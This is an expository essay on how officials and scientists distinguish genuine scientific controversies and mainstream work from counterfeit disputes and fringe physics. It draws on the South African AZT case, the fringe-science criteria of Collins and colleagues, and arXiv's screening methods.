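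In the best-known estimate of deaths, Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard calculated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people died because South Africa did not introduce a feasible programme of HIV treatment between 2000 and 2005. These people already had HIV and died for lack of treatment, so their deaths shouldn't be attributed to the dispute over AZT in pregnancy. The team also estimated that 35,000 babies were infected because preventive drugs were not provided. That is much lower than Weinel's figure, partly because they counted only infections they thought the country could realistically have prevented.

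Second-wave sociologists were badly placed to object to Mbeki's decision because they only described how each side argued, which gave them no answer to its defenders. AIDSTruth, a website that opposed AIDS denial, reposted an essay calling for a third wave of science studies. According to the essay, some people had defended the policy as a blow against Western imperialism, on the grounds that nobody could prove beyond doubt that the drugs were safe. In *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* (2007), Weinel used the case to argue against a common assumption in his field, that opening technical decisions to more people generally improves them.

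### How can an official recognise a counterfeit controversy?

A counterfeit controversy is a dispute presented to the public as scientific when the relevant scientists have no such dispute. To show why officials need to recognise one, Weinel imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and sending out a press release. Newspapers report the claim, heavy kiwi eaters with lung cancer come forward, and campaigners demand a ban. Cancer researchers deny the claim, which puts experts on one side of a public dispute. If such a dispute were enough to make a government investigate, anyone could make it spend money investigating any claim.

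Weinel proposed four tests for a genuine scientific controversy, and held that a dispute which fails any one of them is counterfeit:

- Conceptual continuity with science. The people making the claim must intend to fit it into existing science, changing only what their findings require them to change.
- Expertise. The person who starts the dispute must have relevant expertise, whether from training, from time spent among specialists, or from long practice like that of the sheep farmers.
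- Constitutive work. Somebody must have done experiments, theoretical work or systematic observation that supports the claim. This usually means published technical papers, but Weinel allows for work by people outside scientific institutions.
- Explicit argument. Specialists must still be arguing about the claim. If they settled the matter earlier and now ignore it, the controversy is over as far as policy is concerned.

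A book chapter that reached South Africa's health minister in 2000 does not meet the criterion of continuity. Its author claimed that aliens, the CIA and a secret society called the Illuminati had created HIV to reduce the world's population. The minister sent copies to every provincial health department.

Weinel's example of missing constitutive work is the dispute over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested at a press conference that the vaccine might cause autism. He and his colleagues had just published a paper in *The Lancet* describing twelve children, in which they wrote that they had not proved a link with the vaccine. Weinel accepted that Wakefield knew enough to have an opinion, but classed the controversy as counterfeit because Wakefield's research didn't support what he told the press. *The Lancet* retracted the paper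 in 2010 after an inquiry into Wakefield's conduct, but Weinel had reached his conclusion two years earlier without needing to question Wakefield's honesty.

It is harder to tell whether specialists are still arguing. In the 1970s, physicists rejected Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. In 1992 he lobbied the US Congress not to fund LIGO, saying that his own much cheaper detectors were just as sensitive. He was an expert, and he had two papers to cite, one with new calculations and one reporting signals that two detectors had picked up during a supernova in 1987. The physicist Leonid Grishchuk published a refutation, also in 1992. A member of Congress who looked up these papers would have seen a scientific argument in progress.

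In fact the specialists had argued with Weber at conferences in the 1980s, decided that he was wrong, and seen no need to say so in print. Grishchuk's paper was really for politicians. Weinel knew this because Collins had spent years among the physicists. An official would have to ask someone with similar knowledge, and that person might be on one side of the dispute.

Weinel classed the AZT controversy as counterfeit because Mbeki lacked expertise. Mbeki had no relevant training, had met a few scientists briefly, and stayed in touch only with those who thought AZT too toxic. He read papers, but he had not spent long enough with specialists to tell which ones they took seriously.

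This seems the wrong test to rely on, because Mbeki was repeating other people's claim. One of them was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley known for studying the family of viruses that includes HIV, who would probably pass a test of expertise. Politicians can also draw attention to a real scientific dispute that they don't understand, and their ignorance doesn't make it counterfeit. Weinel's own paper has better evidence that the AZT controversy was counterfeit, because it shows that specialists were no longer having the argument. He found that HIV researchers had long since rejected the dissidents' claims and by the late 1990s ignored them, and that almost nobody had published the conclusion Mbeki needed.

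Weinel held that when a controversy is counterfeit, scientists can still investigate the claim and politicians can still reject the policy that scientists favour. He supported further research on Wakefield's suggestion, and said his tests would give no grounds for criticising Mbeki if Mbeki had refused to depend on foreign drug companies or had wanted to spend the money elsewhere. The government had made the spending argument in 1998, and South Africans could have debated it. Once Mbeki presented the matter as an unresolved scientific question, the government could put off the decision while it waited for an answer.

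### From what scientists know to what they aim for

Weinel's test of continuity concerns what people intend, while his other tests concern what they know or have done. He took it from *Rethinking Expertise*, the 2007 book in which Collins and Evans said scientists must intend to preserve as much of existing science as their findings allow. This requirement gave them a better reason for excluding astrology than they had in 2002.

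Collins had begun working on intentions before he proposed the third wave. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), he and the philosopher Martin Kusch asked which human actions a machine could reproduce. A machine can copy a salute, because soldiers try to salute in the same way every time. But a greeting to a friend has to suit the situation, and someone who used exactly the same one every time would soon seem odd or rude. Collins and Kusch argued that we can't identify actions of this kind from outward behaviour alone, since they depend on what people intend, and what people can intend depends on the society they live in. They called the intentions that make a form of life what it is "formative".

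Collins and Evans applied this idea to science in *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017). They described the "formative aspirations" of scientists, who aspire to be honest, expose their claims to criticism, look for corroboration, and judge claims regardless of who made them. Some of these aims come from the norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942.

The book defends science for these values rather than for its success, because officials often need advice in fields where success is rare or the results are not yet in. Economists, for instance, are poor at forecasting recessions, but Collins and Evans would still have a government consult them rather than an astrologer, because economists try to learn from the evidence and answer their critics. Collins and Evans call this position elective modernism, because it asks citizens to choose scientific values as good in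 themselves. It expands on their 2002 remark about the kind of society they like.

The difficulty is that people usually want expert advice because they expect it to work. Honest and open-minded researchers would have been little use to pregnant women in South Africa if AZT had not protected their babies. Scientists' values are a reason to trust them to report their findings fairly, but don't guarantee that the findings are useful. Collins and Evans could reply that Mbeki had to choose whom to ask in 1999, and would have done better to ask people who were trying to find out whether the drug worked. That is a good reason to consult scientists first, though most people would also want to know how well the scientists' past advice had turned out.

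Collins and Evans would let a government overrule the scientific consensus if it says openly that it is doing so and does not misrepresent what scientists think. They proposed a committee of natural and social scientists, nicknamed the Owls, that would report what the consensus on a question is and how strong it is, but would not recommend a policy. Mbeki could still have refused to provide AZT, but only after the committee had reported that specialists saw no live dispute.

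By this time Collins was also more critical of his own field. The sociologist Sergio Sismondo had argued in 2017 that science studies bore no responsibility for "post-truth" politics. Collins, Evans and Weinel replied in *STS as science or politics?* (2017) that the logic of symmetry invites the kind of scepticism about experts that had come to dominate American politics. In *Populism and science* (2019), Collins and Evans placed independent experts, with scientists as the model, alongside the courts among the checks on an elected government.

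Collins wrote the paper on fringe science with Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo in the same period. They say that the third wave gives science its special place because of "the expertise and integrity of its practitioners". Some members of the fringe have doctorates in physics, so expertise alone could not exclude it. The eight characteristics they use to identify fringe science therefore depend heavily on what a group is trying to do.

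## What are the criteria, and how are they applied?

Bartlett did fieldwork among people on the fringe of physics in 2014 and 2015 to find out what they are trying to do. He interviewed 17 active participants in Britain, the United States and Australia, some of whom ran fringe organisations, about their training, inspirations and dealings with mainstream institutions. He also attended the Natural Philosophy Alliance's conference in Baltimore in 2014. In 2015 he attended the Electric Universe conference in Phoenix and the first conference of the John Chappell Natural Philosophy Society, a breakaway from the Alliance, in Boca Raton, Florida. Reyes-Galindo did most of the research on arXiv and viXra and interviewed the founders of both.

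Bartlett took part in the conferences as well as watching them. In Phoenix he presented a paper and chaired a panel that included Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society. In Boca Raton he gave the society's memorial lecture.

An online database linked to the Alliance, intended to catalogue all the world's dissident science, listed 2,290 people by late summer 2014. The most popular interests were relativity (249 people), "new energy" (211), gravity (164) and the aether (108), a medium that physicists once thought carried light. Another 81 people were interested in the idea that the Earth is expanding. The average age was 65.1, compared with 44.7 for men and 40.6 for women among permanent academic staff in British physics. Bartlett, at 37, was by some margin the youngest presenter in Baltimore.

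All of this evidence comes from physics. Collins and colleagues also classify creationism, the tobacco lobby and astrology, but they do so to complete their scheme and suggest future research, so those classifications rest on less fieldwork.

### The marshy ground

Collins and colleagues compare mainstream physics to solid earth and the fringe to water. They call the area between them the marshy ground, where the boundary is unclear and physicists argue over which work is mainstream and which is fringe. Their main example is the foundations of quantum theory, the study of what the theory implies about the world. For long periods physicists thought they should use quantum theory to make calculations and ignore its stranger implications. Journals discounted or wrongly dismissed the work of David Bohm, who had proposed a different interpretation of the theory.

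Some people who worked on these questions were hard to tell apart from the fringe. *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo, 2016), an earlier version of the same paper, describes how physicists at Berkeley formed the Fundamental Fysiks Group in 1975 and applied quantum physics to telepathy and "remote viewing", the supposed ability to see distant places by thought alone. The historian David Kaiser later claimed that work from this quasi-fringe proved valuable for quantum computing and cryptography. One member of the group, John Clauser, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2022. Quantum foundations has also become respectable. In 2015 a physicist told Collins that it was a fashionable subject for a PhD, with large groups at Oxford, Cambridge and several other British universities.

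The marshy ground between mainstream and fringe science makes a sharp boundary hard to draw, because the same topic can attract a future Nobel laureate and people who study telepathy, sometimes in the same group. Collins and colleagues mostly leave this area for later work. They designed their criteria for areas further out, where the differences are easier to see.

### What mainstream science looks like

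Two of the eight characteristics describe mainstream science, and the other six describe ways of departing from it.

**Coherence and authority.** Scientists in a field accept shared limits on which questions to ask, how to answer them, and what kinds of criticism are legitimate. Collins and colleagues call this characteristic "coherent and authoritarian". It is part of the scientific form of life because nobody can check everything personally. For example, a physicist who uses LIGO's detection in her own work trusts the people who built the detector. Collins and colleagues argue that this kind of trust depends on scientists being organised as a community.

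**Individualism.** Scientists also value the person who goes against colleagues and discovers something. Perelman, who declined the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize, is an extreme case, but Collins and colleagues consider his individualism healthy because he let other mathematicians check his proof.

Together these make up Kuhn's essential tension. Collins and colleagues define mainstream science as activity that has this tension and lacks the other six characteristics. They have a term for too much individualism but none for too much authority, so a field that suppressed all dissent would count only as lacking individualism.

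### Six ways of being on the fringe

Three of the six remaining characteristics (the sell-by date, revolutionary intent and counterfeit controversy) develop ideas from Collins's earlier work with Evans and Weinel. The other three are new.

A claim is **past its sell-by date** when scientists once argued hotly about it but have since let the argument drop, whether or not they refuted it. Its supporters refuse to accept that its time has passed, and they can often point out, correctly, that nobody has thoroughly defeated it by logic or observation. Parapsychology is the main example. Weber's gravitational-wave claim seems to fit too, although Collins and colleagues don't use it as an example. According to Collins (2011), in *Gravity's Ghost*, no one else believed it by about 1975, but Weber never changed his mind.

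Unlike the other characteristics, the sell-by date depends on what other scientists do. A group can pass its sell-by date without changing its work if they lose interest. Passing it still marks a small difference in form of life, because scientists decide collectively when an argument is over, and a group that keeps arguing does not accept that decision.

A group shows **pathological individualism** when its members care mainly about individual, unorthodox brilliance and don't recognise that it has to be balanced against the judgement of a community. Any group that lacks coherence and authority has this characteristic automatically. Examples include individual blogs and "green-ink letters", which are sent to prominent scientists to propose a new theory of the universe, often with eccentric lettering and layout. In both cases, the writers publicise their claims before anyone else has assessed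 them.

In the 2016 version, Collins and colleagues added that the term applies to institutions, not individuals, so neither a lone genius nor someone who writes a single green-ink letter is pathological. They call the practice of announcing theories in this way pathological because science could not continue if everyone adopted it.

A group is **primarily oppositional** if it exists mainly to oppose mainstream science. People whose main aim is to find flaws in the theory of relativity meet this criterion. So does the journal *Galilean Electrodynamics*, which a professor of electrical engineering founded in 1989 to promote his case against relativity. It describes itself as publishing papers critical of relativity, quantum mechanics and "other establishment doctrines". Mainstream scientists also criticise each other constantly, but they usually attack a specific result to advance the field,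 whereas an oppositional group attacks a whole field and treats advancing it as secondary.

**Revolutionary intent.** The group aims to transform science radically. Collins and Evans require continuity with existing science. Collins and colleagues build on this, saying that a scientist whose findings really demand a revolution should be a reluctant revolutionary, changing as few concepts, assumptions and experimental procedures as possible.

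Collins and colleagues consider how much of science a person sets out to change, regardless of how much eventually changes. They say that Einstein did not primarily intend to change physicists' understanding of space and time, although he did so. Weber would have been a similar case if other physicists had believed him. Max Planck, whose work led to quantum theory, tried until his last days to reconcile the new physics with the old.

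Collins and colleagues give three examples of going too far: giving old books more weight relative to observation and experiment, looking to the general public instead of fellow experts to confirm research findings, and trying to overturn the second law of thermodynamics. That law rules out, for example, an engine that runs forever on heat from its surroundings. They accept that someone might one day have a scientific case for overturning the law, but they would expect that person to make it with the greatest reluctance.

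Someone can want to reform scientific institutions without being on the fringe. A scientist can point out, for instance, that peer review doesn't work very well. Applying the criterion therefore requires judging which parts of science are essential and which could change.

**Norm-violating or counterfeit.** The work breaks the norms that Merton described, such as judging claims regardless of who makes them. Collins and colleagues have in mind the research that tobacco and oil lobbies paid for to make the public think that scientists disagreed. Such a study may look like any other. They expect this characteristic to help policy-makers only rarely, because much of the fringe respects the norms and some mainstream scientists don't.

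A group has an **oblique orientation** when scientists aren't its audience. Astrologers want to appeal to the public. Fringe archaeologists who write about King Arthur are mostly supplying material for popular books, and people who say the Moon landings were faked don't expect scientists to use the idea in their work. Collins and colleagues doubt whether these activities are candidates for the label "science", since the people involved aren't trying to contribute to it.

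### Putting the characteristics together

Collins and colleagues apply the eight characteristics to a list of activities, ordered roughly from most to least mainstream. The table gives the main characteristics they name in discussing each activity.

| Activity | Main characteristics |
|---|---|
| Mainstream science | Coherence and authority; individualism |
| Foundations of quantum theory | Coherence and authority; individualism |
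| Parapsychology | Coherence and authority; individualism; past its sell-by date |
| Natural Philosophy Alliance | Pathological individualism; primarily oppositional; some revolutionary intent |
| Individual blogs and green-ink letters | Pathological individualism |
| Creationism and intelligent design | Revolutionary intent |
| Tobacco and oil lobbies | Norm-violating or counterfeit |
| Astrology | Oblique orientation |

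The activities at the bottom of the table have little in common. Creationists and tobacco lobbyists, for example, are on the fringe for unrelated reasons. Collins and colleagues say that their analysis uses Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Members of a family may share a nose, a walk or a temper without any single feature being common to them all. Similarly, no single characteristic is necessary for being on the fringe, and there is no cutoff score. Some activities may or may not have a given characteristic, and Collins and colleagues accept that their assignments can never be exact.

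Collins and colleagues' definition of the mainstream sounds stricter than this, since it requires the absence of all six fringe characteristics. An official who took it literally would have to expel a university department from science over a single norm violation. They can't mean that, given what they say about mainstream scientists who break the norms. It makes more sense for the official to treat the characteristics as a profile and ask which ones are central to what a group does.

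Quantum foundations gets the same profile as the rest of the mainstream, even though arXiv has diverted many of its practitioners to a low-status category or excluded them. Collins and colleagues comment that the criteria operating there are "more subtle". The eight characteristics therefore give little help to an official judging a borderline case, because researchers who argue with one another, publish and try to build on existing physics count as mainstream, whatever their colleagues think of them.

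### The Natural Philosophy Alliance

Collins and colleagues use the Natural Philosophy Alliance, the case Bartlett knew best, as their model of the fringe. The Alliance was one of the largest and most active fringe organisations. In 2014, its twentieth year, it claimed just over 130 paid-up members and more than 800 on its website. It gave an award and held annual conferences lasting several days. The proceedings of the 2013 conference ran to nearly 400 pages.

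The Alliance doesn't have an oblique orientation, because its members want to do physics and to do it better. Bartlett saw evidence of this after the Baltimore conference, where one speaker's material implied support for the belief that God created the Earth a few thousand years ago. In a heated email exchange, several members objected, as physicists at any university would have, that this was unscientific because it came from reading the Bible and not from observation and experiment.

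But members who objected had no good way to tell a speaker that his work didn't belong, because the Alliance rejects the idea of shared authority. One of its leaders, David de Hilster, told its 2012 conference that consensus was "not only wrong, but detrimental and dangerous", and compared science to art, where nobody would want every painter to paint alike. The Alliance's statement of principles quotes Galileo as saying that one person's reasoning is worth more than the authority of a thousand. Collins and colleagues classify the Alliance as pathologically individualistic because it lacks coherence and authority.

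They consider the word "pathological" justified because a scientist who took the principle seriously, and accepted no authority except logic and data, would have to repeat everyone else's observations and calculations herself. Even if she counted other people's observations as data, she would still have to decide whose to believe, and she can't do that by logic alone.

The Alliance also defines itself mainly by what it opposes. Its website listed what was wrong with contemporary physics, including the Big Bang, relativity and plate tectonics, and said that most members thought science had taken a huge wrong turn in the early twentieth century. Members agreed much less about what should replace these theories. At the conferences, Bartlett heard one delegate argue for an expanding Earth, another for an electric universe, and a third for an eternal and evolving one. A fringe physicist told him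 that everyone arrives "believing they're the new Einstein" and won't organise around a single theory because each has their own to promote. The physicist blamed this on the mainstream, which he said had silenced the alternative.

The organisation's history fits this description. The Alliance split in the summer of 2014, and the committees of the two resulting bodies were soon in conflict, although many people belonged to both. Collins and colleagues found that fringe organisations continually split and re-form, and that many are associated with a single named person. They take this as a sign that people who distrust authority in physics also distrust it in their own organisations. This reading is plausible, but small voluntary societies of all kinds are prone to quarrels, and Collins and colleagues don't compare the Alliance with other kinds of society, such as chess federations.

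The Alliance also had some revolutionary intent, since it wanted to return to an ancient Greek approach to nature based on reasoning from axioms. Collins and colleagues choose to reserve the "sell-by date" criterion for movements whose main purpose isn't opposition, so they don't apply it to anti-relativity movements. Those movements could also meet it, because physicists stopped arguing about relativity decades ago.

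Collins and colleagues think that the Alliance's members got their picture of science from science itself. Scientists often describe their work as a matter of logic and evidence, in which status counts for nothing and a lone individual can overturn an orthodoxy. Many people on the fringe believe this description and conclude that they are the only ones living up to it. Collins and colleagues add that sociologists who champion the fringe are promoting the same individualistic picture, which their own field spent the 1970s trying to get rid of.

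### Creationism

Creationists direct their claims at science, and some want scientists and schools to adopt those claims, so their orientation isn't oblique. Collins and colleagues also don't rely on creationists being wrong about the age of the Earth.

Collins and colleagues look at what creationists do with evidence. Einstein proposed new ideas about space and time to make sense of physics as a whole, and left them to be tested against observation. Creationists begin by changing what counts as evidence. In the 2016 version, Collins and colleagues described this as giving old books of obscure origin a much higher status within science. In 2017 they said that creationists change the order of evidence to make a special place for divine intervention, not to fit an awkward observation into the rest of science. On either description, creationists have revolutionary intent and are not reluctant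 about it.

Intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent designer, is harder to classify because its supporters don't usually cite scripture. Collins and colleagues reply in a footnote that the hypothesis is unfalsifiable, leads to no new research, and would not be proposed by anyone without the influence of religious books. Falsifiability is Popper's test, the kind of philosopher's rule that the sociological criteria were meant to improve on. Only the point about religious influence concerns what the group is trying to do, and it requires an official to attribute a motive that many supporters of intelligent design would deny.

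### Parapsychology

Parapsychology shows how little it can take to put a group on the fringe. Collins and colleagues limit their claim to "scientific parapsychology", the kind that researchers do in university departments.

These parapsychologists run careful experiments, analyse them statistically and publish in peer-reviewed journals, so they address other scientists and accept the judgement of a community. That rules out oblique orientation and pathological individualism. They aren't primarily oppositional, because they aren't against anything in particular. They want to add to existing science and keep the rest, so they don't have revolutionary intent either. Collins and colleagues conclude that seven of the eight characteristics don't distinguish parapsychology from mainstream science.

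The exception is the sell-by date. Parapsychologists have been making claims for a very long time without a breakthrough, and mainstream scientists have stopped paying attention. Collins and colleagues say that the field's critics are now mostly philosophers, stage magicians and amateur sceptics. This exaggerates a little, since Bem's experiments on precognition, published in a leading psychology journal in 2011, started a long argument among psychologists. But much of that argument was about how psychologists use statistics, and few of them treated precognition as an open question.

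This classification is consistent with Collins and Pinch's earlier studies, but the criteria give officials a basis for decisions, which those studies did not. An official can accept that parapsychologists are trying to do science without taking their claims as a starting point, because the scientific community no longer considers those claims.

Unorthodox theories of HIV are a borderline case. Their supporters oppose mainstream medicine more openly than parapsychologists oppose physics, but Collins and Weinel had classed these theories as past their sell-by date. Collins and colleagues defend that classification by saying that the opposition could be a result of holding the alternative theory and not the main reason for holding it. To apply that distinction, an official would have to know whether a dissident doubted the mainstream first or adopted the theory first, and many dissidents may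 not know this themselves.

### Organisations that are harder to classify

The three cases above are fairly clear, partly because Collins and colleagues chose them as examples. They also classify about a dozen other organisations and journals, usually in a few sentences, and some of these classifications are less convincing.

The Thunderbolts Project, which runs the Electric Universe conferences, is one of the better fringe groups. Its supporters believe that electricity, not gravity, shapes events in space. Although this is as unorthodox as anything in the Alliance, the Project's members agree on a theory, and people come to its conferences to listen as well as to present. The 2015 conference had more than 200 attendees. A team is also testing whether the Sun is electrical, and a private foundation reported offering more than two million dollars for this joint experimental programme. Collins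 and colleagues conclude that the Project avoids pathological individualism. The criteria can therefore separate two groups that most physicists would dismiss equally quickly.

Collins and colleagues do find other fringe characteristics in the Project. It relies on ancient myths as records of cosmic catastrophes, publishes popular books and values the insights of people who aren't scientists, which suggests both oblique orientation and revolutionary intent. Opposition to the mainstream may also be a strong motive. In the 2016 version, they said that explaining the whole universe by electricity would not in itself be revolutionary in their sense, because it would change physicists' theories without changing the institution of science. In 2017 they removed this sentence and added the overthrow of the second law of thermodynamics to their examples of revolutionary intent. These changes make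 it less clear how far a theory can depart from accepted physics before the departure alone counts against it.

Collins and colleagues say that *Progress in Physics*, a journal founded in 2005, has revolutionary intent because its editors published a Declaration of Academic Freedom, which argued that peer review had become a tool of censorship. They say much the same of viXra and the *General Science Journal* because of how these publish papers. Yet they had also said that people can want to change peer review without being on the fringe. They could reply that these outlets want to remove the community's judgement, which would change something essential. But they don't spell this out, and an official assessing a new journal would need to know which changes to peer review put it on the fringe.

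Some of the evidence is thin. Collins and colleagues say that the Telesio-Galilei Academy of Science is "certainly" pathologically individualistic, and they cite Galileo's name in its title as an indication. Galileo is a favourite of the fringe because he defied authority and was right, but his name is weak evidence because mainstream institutions use it too, as the European Union did for its satellite navigation system. The Academy's gold medals for "courageous departures from conventional perceptions" are better evidence. Collins and colleagues say they don't know enough to confidently classify *Apeiron*, a journal whose editors held academic posts but which published work by fringe physicists.

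### What an official should do with the answer

The criteria are meant to help policy-makers decide which dissenters they can leave out when working out the mainstream consensus. Collins and colleagues' firmest advice is that a policy-maker who wants to understand the scientific consensus "can ignore any claims arising out of creationism", because creationism isn't continuous with science. Their advice is milder for groups driven primarily by opposition to the mainstream. They say there are grounds for taking these groups' views less seriously.

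They give no separate advice for a group that is only past its sell-by date. They think policy should begin from the consensus, which implies that an official shouldn't start from the group's claims. But this gives the official no reason to think badly of the researchers, and a funder with money to spare could support them without regarding them as cranks.

An official can apply some of these criteria herself. Much of the evidence against the Natural Philosophy Alliance came from its own website, which she could read in an afternoon without knowing any physics. The site included the group's mission statement and a list of problems it saw with physics. Oblique orientation is also easy to spot, since she only has to see whom a group is addressing. She would need more help with the sell-by date, because she can't tell whether scientists have stopped arguing about something unless she asks them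 or someone who knows them well. She would also need help identifying paid research, since a lobby that wants to fabricate doubt has good reason to hide its funding.

Collins and colleagues hope the criteria will enrich scientists' own judgement about whom to take seriously, help justify it to outsiders and possibly qualify it. They don't expect the criteria to replace that judgement.

### What doesn't count as a criterion

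Bartlett noticed that fringe physicists tended to be old, that many were engineers, and that some believed in conspiracies. Collins and colleagues stress that they don't use any of these traits to identify the fringe, because each applies to only some of the people there. A hurried official might be tempted to use them as a shortcut.

They explain the age difference by the fact that retired scientists have time for unpaid work and no longer have a career to lose. A young physicist with the same doubts about relativity might be keeping quiet.

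At least 11 of the 31 speakers at the 2014 Electric Universe conference had a background in engineering, five of them in electrical engineering. Berry, the former journal editor, thought that engineers' sound practical grasp of electromagnetism can make it harder for them to accept the counterintuitive consequences of relativity. A member of the Alliance with a background in electrical engineering gave Bartlett a more flattering explanation, that engineers aren't attached to dogma. He said he judges physics by whether he can build something with it or verify it by experiment. He recalled that engineers had thought Einstein's warped spacetime was nonsense when the first GPS satellites went up, and that some changed their minds when the corrections based on it worked.

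The conspiracy theories were mostly antisemitic. Bartlett and his colleagues found that people in some fringe organisations could chat over dinner about claims that Jewish physicists protected relativity because Einstein had supported Israel. Collins and colleagues wrote to several senior mainstream physicists, who said they had never heard of such accusations. These beliefs would plainly violate one of Merton's norms, since they judge a theory by its supporters' religion, but Collins and colleagues add that they would do so "not in a policy-useful way". Some of the people in their study are physicists with mainstream jobs, who would be horrified to be associated with such views.

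Collins and colleagues don't quite keep to their general rule of leaving conspiracy talk out of the assessment. When they classify the Institute for Basic Research, which the physicist Ruggero Santilli founded to promote his own theory of mechanics, they say that its supporters' readiness to endorse the idea of a Jewish conspiracy could make the institute both norm-violating and revolutionary. They might argue that the belief is central to this group but merely common in others. Without such an argument, an official should follow the general rule.

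Apart from the sell-by date, the characteristics all concern a group's aims and how it pursues them. Collins and colleagues also describe social ties, but only as background. They found that the same people appear in several fringe organisations. Cynthia Kolb Whitney, for example, was president of the Natural Philosophy Alliance and edited *Galilean Electrodynamics*. Myron Evans, who ran an institute devoted to his own unified theory of physics, received a gold medal from the Telesio-Galilei Academy. These ties help to show that much of the fringe is a community rather than a collection of isolated eccentrics, but they don't distinguish it from mainstream physics, where people also edit one another's journals and award one another medals.

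## How do scientists use social ties to decide what to ignore?

Physicists rely on social ties when they decide what to read, although Collins and colleagues left these ties out of their eight characteristics. *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (Collins, 2014) reports a small survey of how physicists do this. An earlier version, *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, came out as a working paper in 2011.

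### A paper that nobody wanted to read

In late 2010 a physicist sent Collins a paper he had just published in *Progress in Physics*, the journal whose editors had called peer review a tool of censorship. Collins gives him the pseudonym John Clapham. Clapham argued that LIGO and similar detectors, on which physicists had spent a billion dollars, could never work. The detectors send laser light through a vacuum, and he said that gravitational waves would have a visible effect only if the light passed through an insulating material, such as a gas.

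Clapham's paper looked respectable. He worked in the physics department of an established university, and a gravitational-wave physicist told Collins, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper."

Collins emailed the paper to twelve scientists who worked on gravitational-wave detection, and ten replied. Five held or had held prominent posts in the field, three were leading theorists, and two were less senior analysts. He told them he wanted to know what they did with papers like this one, not whether its argument was valid. None of the ten planned to study it further. None had heard of it before, two knew of the journal, and one was sure of having heard of Clapham.

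Physicists have to ignore most papers, including good ones. One of the ten kept a folder of about 800 papers he had downloaded but not yet read. Collins used the replies and his own knowledge of the field to list eight reasons for ignoring Clapham. The table sorts them by whether they concern the paper's content or its author's social position, and shows which ones Collins thought he could have used himself.

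| Reason for ignoring the paper | What it concerns | Could Collins use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists' training directs their attention elsewhere | Social position | No |
| Something is wrong with the style | Presentation | No |
| They have never heard of the journal | Social position | No |
| They have never heard of the author | Social position | No |
| They have never come across this paper or similar ones by him | Social position | No |
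| The author has little record of scientific accomplishment | Social position | No |
| The author and the journal mostly cite a small circle | Social position | Perhaps |
| Arguments against relativity are past their sell-by date | Partly content | Yes |

Only one of the ten said he could dismiss the paper on purely technical grounds. Some years earlier he had calculated how detectors like LIGO's respond to gravitational waves, and his results disagreed with Clapham's. But as Collins points out, those calculations relied on premises that Clapham was challenging.

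The replies contained more physics than the list suggests. One physicist said that Clapham ignored many experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction. A couple of others said that his effects, if real, would have shown up in other kinds of experiment. Collins counts these remarks under the sell-by date, but they are claims about evidence, even if nobody checked them against the paper. When physicists say a topic is past its sell-by date, they may be remembering an argument their field has already had. One senior theorist had considered anti-relativity papers until the mid-1990s, long after most of his colleagues stopped.

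The survey covers one paper and one field. Collins argues that ten replies are enough, because members of such a close community share their judgements and he was not trying to calculate an average. The replies were indeed similar. However, in his questionnaire, Collins first asked the physicists whether they had heard of the journal, the author and the paper, and then asked why they would not read on. This order may have made those three factors seem more important than they would on an ordinary working day.

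### Why an outsider can't use the list

Collins had studied these physicists for almost forty years, so he reasoned that if he couldn't use one of their reasons, people with less experience couldn't either. He had never heard of Clapham or the journal, but he could conclude nothing from that because he didn't know which authors and journals a physicist ought to have heard of. He recognised only that Clapham was attacking relativity, and guessed from this how the others would react.

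Four of the physicists noticed that Clapham heavily cited himself and a few obscure journals, and one described his work as coming from "planet [Clapham]". An official could also count these citations, but she would not know how many are too many. One of the physicists pointed out that Collins's own paper about Clapham cited Collins at a similar rate.

Even physicists in other specialties may lack the domain discrimination needed here. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and told Collins that he found nothing that would obviously warn the public or a physicist in a different specialty.

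These habits probably also explain why LIGO's physicists answered the Copenhagen group in 2017 but ignored the papers on viXra. The group came from a well-known institute and worked much as LIGO did. A scientist's reputation can get even a strange claim a hearing, but not forever. Joseph Weber's colleagues refuted some of his later papers when they would have ignored the same claims from a stranger, but by 1996 they ignored him too.

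The physicists knew they might be making a mistake. One mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein", and another said that Clapham might have a grand insight but that finding out would take an enormous effort. Collins argues that policy-makers don't have to settle whether the physicists were mistaken. He asks us to imagine Clapham advising on policy without knowing whether he will turn out to be himself or a mainstream physicist. Collins thinks even Clapham would then agree that his paper, given how the specialists received it, was not enough to change LIGO's direction. This seems right for a large project that is already under way. It is less clear that Clapham would agree to being ignored entirely, which is what happened.

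### How arXiv screens papers

A physicist can ignore a paper privately, but arXiv has to decide what to do with every paper it receives. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 for a small community whose members already exchanged unpublished papers. By the middle of the 2010s, physicists were posting 70 to 80 per cent of their journal papers there first. Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, describes how arXiv screened about 100,000 submissions a year with fewer than six full-time staff and 135 listed moderators, nearly all of them volunteers. He interviewed Ginsparg, five moderators and several people who had trouble getting papers accepted. arXiv used the procedure below in 2015 and 2016.

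arXiv required authors to prove some connection to the field before anyone looked at their work. From January 2004, first-time authors needed endorsements from two people who already posted in the same category. Endorsers who stopped posting there lost the right to endorse. Authors at recognised academic institutions could qualify automatically, and their papers got much less scrutiny or none. Ginsparg described the intended community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". arXiv also preferred papers in LaTeX, a typesetting system which physicists learn as students but most amateurs never learn.

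Software then checked each paper for technical problems, such as duplicate files, and ran two tests on its text. One test used a naive Bayesian filter to sort papers by subject, ignoring common words and looking at technical ones such as "superconductivity" or "black hole". For each category, such a filter starts with the probability that any paper belongs there, then multiplies it by the probability of each of the paper's words appearing in papers of that category. The category with the highest product is the best match. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others.

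Ginsparg built this filter to save moderators time by detecting a paper's subject, but he noticed that the papers it couldn't place in any category were often fringe papers. He was surprised that it seemed to be detecting quality. One possible reason is that people without a physicist's training combine terms from fields that specialists keep apart.

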